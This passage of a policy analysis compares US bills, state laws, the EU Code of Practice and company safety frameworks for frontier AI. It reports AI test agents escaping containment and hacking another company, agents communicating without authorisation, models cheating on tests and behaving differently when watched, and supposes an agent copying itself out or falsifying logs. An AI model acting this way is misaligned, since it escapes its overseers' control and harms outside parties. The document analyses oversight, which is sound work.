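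### Trahan's revision

Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November but has not published the full text. The revised bill would make section 9(b) a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

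A federal floor needs a way to decide which state laws are more protective. This is simple if the federal and state laws require the same audit but the state requires it twice as often. It is harder if the state law covers more companies but gives them longer to report an incident. Congress could direct courts to compare the laws one duty at a time or as a whole, or it could leave the decision to the Under Secretary. A vague test would cause years of litigation, which supporters of a single standard fear.

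### One national standard or a floor

The main argument for a ceiling is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for one product. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules when they introduced the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). There is also a good case for a national authority to set the rules because a catastrophe caused by AI would cross state borders.

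The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers AI laws in general, and most of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 have nothing to do with frontier models. Removing three very similar laws that affect a handful of wealthy developers would save far less.

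Supporters of a floor argue that Congress has been slower than the states and might replace good laws with a weak one. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set mandatory safety standards while letting states go further. Its members ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The history of the state laws supports their case. Illinois added audits to California's model within a year, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors then included their own audit requirement. A ceiling would have prevented any state from trying audits first.

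The choice between a federal ceiling and a floor depends largely on whether federal rules would keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act provides for annual reviews of its framework requirements, which weakens the argument that a ceiling would freeze the law. But an administration opposed to strict rules would choose the official who carries out those reviews, and under a ceiling the states could do nothing about a poor choice. A floor would leave companies with some variation between states, but a federal mistake would do less damage.

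### Rival proposals

Other proposals differ mainly in what the government could do about a dangerous model, and when.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Order by the Department of Homeland Security to slow or shut it down |
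| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Senate bill | Ban on deployment if the developer does not take part in federal testing |
| American AI Security Act | House bill | Conditions set by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Permanent ban on developing "superintelligent" AI |
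| SAFE AI Act | Published outline | Emergency authority, with details still to come |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft sent to members of Congress | Order by a federal judge at the Commerce Department's request |

**Shutting models down.** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, which the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*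 (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that incident, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to other parties. The agents involved were in a test and used an unreleased model.

**Testing before release.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test the AI models that use the most computing power. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the tests would look for loss-of-control scenarios and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. A developer that deployed a model without meeting the testing programme's requirements would have to pay at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The department would use the test results to recommend permanent rules, possibly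 including licences.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension to 60. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons as subjects of the review. The bill would make the voluntary approach of Executive Order 14409 compulsory and widen its scope, but apparently not to loss of control.

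**Banning superintelligence.** Senator Sanders and Representative Casar argue that slowing development isn't enough when companies are trying to build systems that people could not control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sanders proposes 20 years in prison for developing superintelligence. With a ban, no one would have to decide after each test how much risk is acceptable. But a developer can't be sure before training how capable a model will be, so prosecutors and courts would need a measurable sign that someone was building superintelligence. If that sign were training compute, the ban would miss small, efficient models.

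**The SAFE AI Act.** Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published their outline on the same day as Trahan's. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would leave Utah and other states room for their own safeguards, so some congressional Republicans also support a floor. The sponsors are still seeking expert advice on the text.

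### What the companies propose

Anthropic's draft has much in common with the FRONTIER Act, including safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluators and preemption of some state laws. It would also protect whistleblowers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster as large as those in the state laws, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend the model, and it would first have to convince a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the government acts first and the developer can go to court later. Anthropic's preference for a court ruling first is understandable after its experience in June, but it means a dangerous model could stay in use while a judge studied the evidence.

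On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that would require considerably more of developers. They would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts thought this would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

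The waiting period is the most original part, since none of the bills limits how fast AI can improve AI. A legal limit would also suit Anthropic commercially. It says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and a company that slows down falls behind its competitors unless a law slows them too. Congress therefore has good reason to ask other experts how long the delay should be, though Anthropic's commercial interest isn't a reason to reject the idea.

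OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. It includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" that would link federal contracts to compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that these requirements rely on test methods that don't exist yet, and that the blueprint lists obligations without explaining what has to come first. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because it gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to write rules for a largely new auditing profession.

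### After the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then.

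Democratic control makes a federal ceiling on state rules much less likely. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that sets one, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a floor. Some members of both parties are also interested in new rules. More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by two Democrats and a Republican. But Democrats have not settled who will be in charge of AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

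Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Senate Republican leader John Thune and his fellow Republican Ted Cruz have been working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on their own bill about catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

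It is uncertain whether Trump would use his veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies in June. Trump has since promised not to "stifle" the industry, but the accord he signed with the companies in September leaves open the option of turning their commitments into law later. He might also accept binding safety rules in return for limits on state regulation, though Democrats now have less reason to grant those limits than any other concession.

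If the two sides can't agree, the state laws will stay in force and probably multiply. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and will have gained full control of six more state governments. The technology industry may then find a federal floor more attractive, because a strong one would give states less reason to write their own rules.

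## How far do the rules rest on companies' own safety frameworks?

The EU Code of Practice, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all rely on developers' own safety frameworks, an idea that legislators took from the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Regulators who build on these frameworks benefit from developers' knowledge of their own models. But they also inherit the frameworks' gaps and vague wording, and companies can rewrite them.

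### What the leading frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but they don't all choose the same capabilities. The table compares how their frameworks treat automated AI research and the four risks that the EU Code requires companies to assess.

| Is there a threshold for this risk? | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
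|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological only | Chemical and biological only | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings | No separate threshold | Yes, combined with AI research |
| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising gap is Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold, given that the hacking skills of its Mythos models alarmed governments. A company can still act on a risk for which it has no threshold. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Mythos only to selected partners, although its policy did not require this.

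Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 and would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches the misalignment threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely.

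For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan next to its recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher weapons threshold, it recommends more protection than it promises to provide. It plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters and vetting of users, to more kinds of request. For the industry, it recommends protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. This would probably include security that can withstand most operations by leading state hackers, which is level "SL4" on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND.

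OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Other dangers, including nuclear weapons and models that undermine their safeguards, fall into "research categories", which have no thresholds. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" capability level. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

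OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not include misalignment as a tracked category, but a High rating for cybersecurity can trigger safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

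Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research. The April 2026 version merged the AI research area with misalignment. This makes sense because a model that does much of a laboratory's research has many opportunities to sabotage it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its "thin" section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

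Meta's and xAI's frameworks differ from each other as much as from these three. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that Meta included conditions for halting development and addressed how often it would evaluate its models and how it would bring out their full capabilities in tests. METR found none of these elements in xAI's framework. Both companies said who was accountable for their framework and how they would update it. METR checked only whether a framework contained each element, so a vague condition for halting development counts as much as a precise one.

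### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

A model is at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had such capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations completed over the previous few days.

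OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It began a limited release two days later, 27 days after its first public warning. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

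The threshold had an effect, because OpenAI changed how it handled Astra before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level. But even the highest level did not prevent a release, since the framework allows one if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough.

Unlike American state law, the EU Code requires a signatory to always have a risk tier above the one its model has reached. If OpenAI's tiers under the Code match the levels in its own framework, it has to define a tier above Critical and decide what safeguards that tier would require.

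### Anthropic and automated research

Anthropic has reached a threshold that is harder to measure. Its policy gives two ways of meeting the threshold for automated AI research. The simpler one is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three things must be true:

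1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to cause even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in "effective" scale. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the pace of progress has doubled if that increase happens in one year.

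In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. With a ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold annual increase, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

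On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This is a sensible use of such a threshold, because by the time benchmarks confirm faster progress, the research that caused it has already been done. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

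Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for dangerous behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to do more ambitious security research, test systematically for misalignment, and publish reports on all of this work, reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic also planned to develop an internal team and method that could find more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public bug bounties. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal for its biological weapons safeguards in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

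OpenAI's comparable threshold is much higher. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could therefore be above Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's. A law that required both companies to follow their own frameworks would treat the same situation differently at each company.

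### The documents that the law applies to

The EU Code prescribes much of what a safety framework contains, while the state laws require large developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them. Under either approach, the rules do not necessarily cover a company's best-known safety policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

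A company has an ordinary reason to keep separate documents, because its own policy may omit subjects that the law includes, as the missing thresholds for manipulation show. But separate documents also let a company keep its most demanding promises out of the one that the attorney general can enforce. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has accused Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker compliance framework, without any binding provisions on internal use. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's list of complaints and describes Amodei's reply.

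If Calvin is right, California's approach is limited because a company can accurately describe its internal use, as SB 53 requires, without promising anything specific. Breaking a promise made in a separate policy would not in itself violate the company's duty to follow the framework required by law. If the company claimed to be keeping the promise, the attorney general might still have a case under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

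### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, apparently without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and according to Fortune (2026), the framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities.

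OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in this model.

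OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable as safety policy, because a model that answers one programming question at a time has fewer opportunities for sabotage than an agent that works alone for days. But OpenAI published the clarification together with the model to which the exception applied. Anyone who had read only the framework would not have known for certain which safeguards to expect. The exception also depended on the model's autonomy, which OpenAI could measure only indirectly.

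By early December, California's attorney general had not announced any action over the claim, and no court had ruled on it. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework required. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not extend that rule to safety frameworks. If courts accept any plausible interpretation a developer gives of its own framework, developers will have another reason to write vague promises.

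OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by changing the framework before the release. It would have had to justify the change publicly, but not to show that the change was safe. The EU Code would let the AI Office ask a different question: whether the risk from GPT-5.3-Codex was acceptable with the safeguards it actually had. (The AI Office did not yet have enforcement powers in February.)

### How Anthropic lowered its standard

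The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. The promise was never quite absolute, and the second version let the company use temporary measures if it could not implement the required safeguards immediately, provided those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

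Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

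The argument has some force. If competitors are close behind, a pause by one company delays the technology by only a few months, and the company could lose its influence over them. But a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to decide whether to keep it, and less than nine months later it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

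Other revisions also changed a requirement around the time it became hard to meet. Readers can compare these revisions using Anthropic (2026) and the policy's change log.

| Revision | The difficulty at the time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline | It lengthened the interval to six months |
| May 2025 | It was about to apply its ASL-3 security standard to a new model for the first time | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop |
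| February 2026 | It was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold for AI research | It replaced mandatory safeguards for future models with plans and recommendations |
| July 2026 | It could not settle on a workable definition of "dramatic acceleration" | It specified that a constant or slowing overall pace of progress would not count |

Each change can be defended. For example, Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, and it published extra reports on sabotage in early 2026 when it could no longer confidently rule out that the research threshold had been reached. It also strengthened some parts of the policy, for instance by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports.

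The table still shows why a company is a poor judge of its own limits. It may be right that a requirement is impractical and also have a commercial interest in removing it. Anthropic at least documents its changes and admits its lapses. If SB 53 had applied to the policy in 2024, running the tests three days late could have been a violation, but lengthening the testing interval in advance would have been lawful.

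### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic replaced the general pledge with commitments that depend on what its rivals do. It promises to delay if it has developed a model above the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The promise holds until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it loses that lead, it may proceed even if its model is no safer than before.

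Under a separate commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. This could reward cooperation, but the commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic may still choose to pause in other circumstances. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

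OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

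That last condition makes OpenAI's clause stricter than one that simply lets the company copy its least careful rival. But the usual objection to marginal-risk clauses still applies to its test of overall risk, because a company can easily conclude that it adds little to a danger its rival has already created.

### Which rules would prevent this?

California's law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. New York's new office could write rules that make such changes harder. Illinois will require auditors, who can discover that a company broke its framework, but they may find no violation if the company weakened the framework first.

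The EU Code is the strongest of the rules now in force. By signing it, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to proceed if they find the risk from a model unacceptable, whatever their own policies allow. The AI Office accepts clauses about competitors only in exceptional circumstances. The Code would also have made Anthropic's May 2025 revision harder to defend, because signatories must protect their most capable models from insiders. However, the AI Office would have to show that a particular change made a company's criteria for acceptable risk inadequate.

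The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would address the problem more directly than disclosure does, because a company could not remove the federal minimum requirements from its framework.

Anthropic's position is closer to this than its retreat might suggest. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract employees and customers, which pushes competitors to adopt them, but the essay also proposes legislation.

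Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which suggests that Anthropic is reluctant to apply the stricter rule alone.

### Lessons from other industries

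Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The government requires a company to analyse the dangers of its own work and plan how to control them, instead of prescribing equipment or setting a fixed limit on harm. This suits industries such as frontier AI, where companies know much more than the regulator and differ so much that a rule that fits one may be useless for another. Writing a plan may also help AI companies discover hazards that nobody had looked for.

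Food safety shows how rules that rely on companies' own plans can work. American meat plants have to identify the points at which contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records. Government inspectors work in the plants, and laboratories can test the meat for salmonella, so a plant has difficulty hiding contamination even if its plan looks good on paper. Frontier AI has no equally good test of whether a plan works. A catastrophe may be rare and have no precedent, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

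Offshore oil is a closer comparison, because its worst accidents are also rare and very severe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The operator writes the case but can't run the installation until the regulator accepts it. Neither the EU Code nor the state laws make a developer wait for such approval.

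Requiring approval doesn't help much if the regulator approves plans without reading them critically. BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the American regulator had approved before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live there. BP had apparently copied material written for the Arctic, and the regulator had not corrected it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a long framework full of standard promises, unless it has enough technical staff to compare the document with the model and with what the company does.

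## How do the rules treat a model that escapes its developer's control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but a state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. The EU Code of Practice probably did call for a report within five days. The two sets of rules differ in how they define loss of control and how far they cover a model that its developer hasn't released.

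### Must someone get hurt?

The EU Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It mentions possible sources, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Companies must assess this risk in advance, so they have to deal with it before a model has misbehaved or hurt anyone.

The American laws refer to loss of control in two places. One is the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes disasters in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The other is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

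1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

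New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, keeps the rule on deception but removes death and injury from the other two categories that mention them. In the U.S. House text, "loss of control of such model" is enough by itself. None of these texts defines the phrase.

Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server and runs for a week, harming nobody, before its developer finds and deletes it. Under the bill, the developer would have to report this because the weights left its systems without authorisation. In the three states, it would have to report only if the agent had used deception, for example by falsifying logs that staff relied on, and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped through an unmonitored gap might be just as dangerous without deceiving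 anyone.

| | Must someone be hurt? | Does deceiving the developer count? | Is a tendency enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, risk assessment | No | Yes, as a source of risk | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois, incident reports | Yes, for loss of control | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), incident reports | No | Same as in the states | No |
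| Executive Order 14409 | No category for loss of control | No | No |

Under the executive order, whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model depends only on its cyber capabilities, not on whether it obeys its developer. A model that repeatedly tried to escape would therefore not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking.

The state laws partly address a model's tendencies by requiring a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer manages the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. The FRONTIER Act doesn't include this risk in its list of subjects a framework must cover, but licensed verification organisations would have to assess the very largest developers' internal use of models.

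### Testing what a model tends to do

The Code tells companies to consider a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities, because a model can do harm that its user didn't ask for. A model that can hack a bank might do so for a criminal, but it might also do so when someone asks it to fix a spreadsheet. The Code's examples of propensities include disregard for the law, collusion with other AI models, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals.

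There was evidence of such tendencies before July. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that METR had reported a few months earlier that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as the run went on. The Code requires checkpoints during development, and a test for collusion at one of them might have revealed the problem before July.

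A model's tendencies also depend on the setting. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. A company that tested only the customer version could therefore get a reassuring result that would not apply to the version its researchers use.

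The Code's security rules also treat a company's own models as possible insider threats, but they are mainly meant to keep model weights from leaving the company's systems. OpenAI has not reported that any weights left its systems in July. The agents acted over the internet while the model kept running on OpenAI's computers, so protecting the weights would not have been enough to stop them.

### Does the EU Act apply before release?

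Lawyers can read the AI Act in at least three ways on this question.

On the narrowest reading, the Act does not apply to a model until its developer places it on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for such activity. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape from a laboratory would not qualify.

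On a broader reading, the Act covers the development of a model that the company intends to release, though a model meant only for research could still fall outside it. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development, and they must also notify the Commission, usually before the main training run. These duties would make little sense if the Act applied only after release.

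The broadest reading of the Act covers some models that a company never sells. It relies on the Commission's view that some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, and that later training by the same provider is part of the original model's lifecycle. If a provider makes a research model by further training a model it already has on the market, the Act could therefore cover the research model as part of the original.

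The last two readings fit Article 55 better, because the article covers risks from development and would do little about them if it applied only after development ended. However, clear wording supports the narrow reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Signatories to the Code commit to assessing and reducing risks, and reporting serious incidents, throughout a model's lifecycle. But the Code explains how to comply with the Act and can't extend it. If a court decided that the Act excludes a research model, OpenAI could argue that its commitments under the Code don't apply to that model either. Companies must give the AI Office a Model Report only when they release a model, so the Office might know little about unreleased models.

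### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center now provides a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports.

By default, the developer submits a summary every three months. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. In New York, the regulator must agree to a different schedule, and under the FRONTIER Act the federal Under Secretary would have to agree.

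Quarterly summaries are too infrequent to warn of an escape. If a developer sent one on 30 June and its agents escaped on 8 July, the next would not be due until 30 September. The office also receives only a summary of the developer's own conclusions, which would omit any secret communication between agents that the developer had not noticed.

Only officials with a specific need to know can see the summaries. New York's law expressly allows its office to share them with other government bodies. California's rule on sharing covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention the summaries. Restricting access protects information that could help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company warned the state about a danger before the danger became public.

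### Who must report an incident, and how quickly?

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Same | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and self-exfiltration | Same | 5 days |
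| EU Code | Death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Same | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same definition | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Same definition | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
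| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident, with no need for injury if control is lost | Under Secretary for AI Security | 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No incident reports to the government | Nobody outside the company | None |

All three states and the bill also require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

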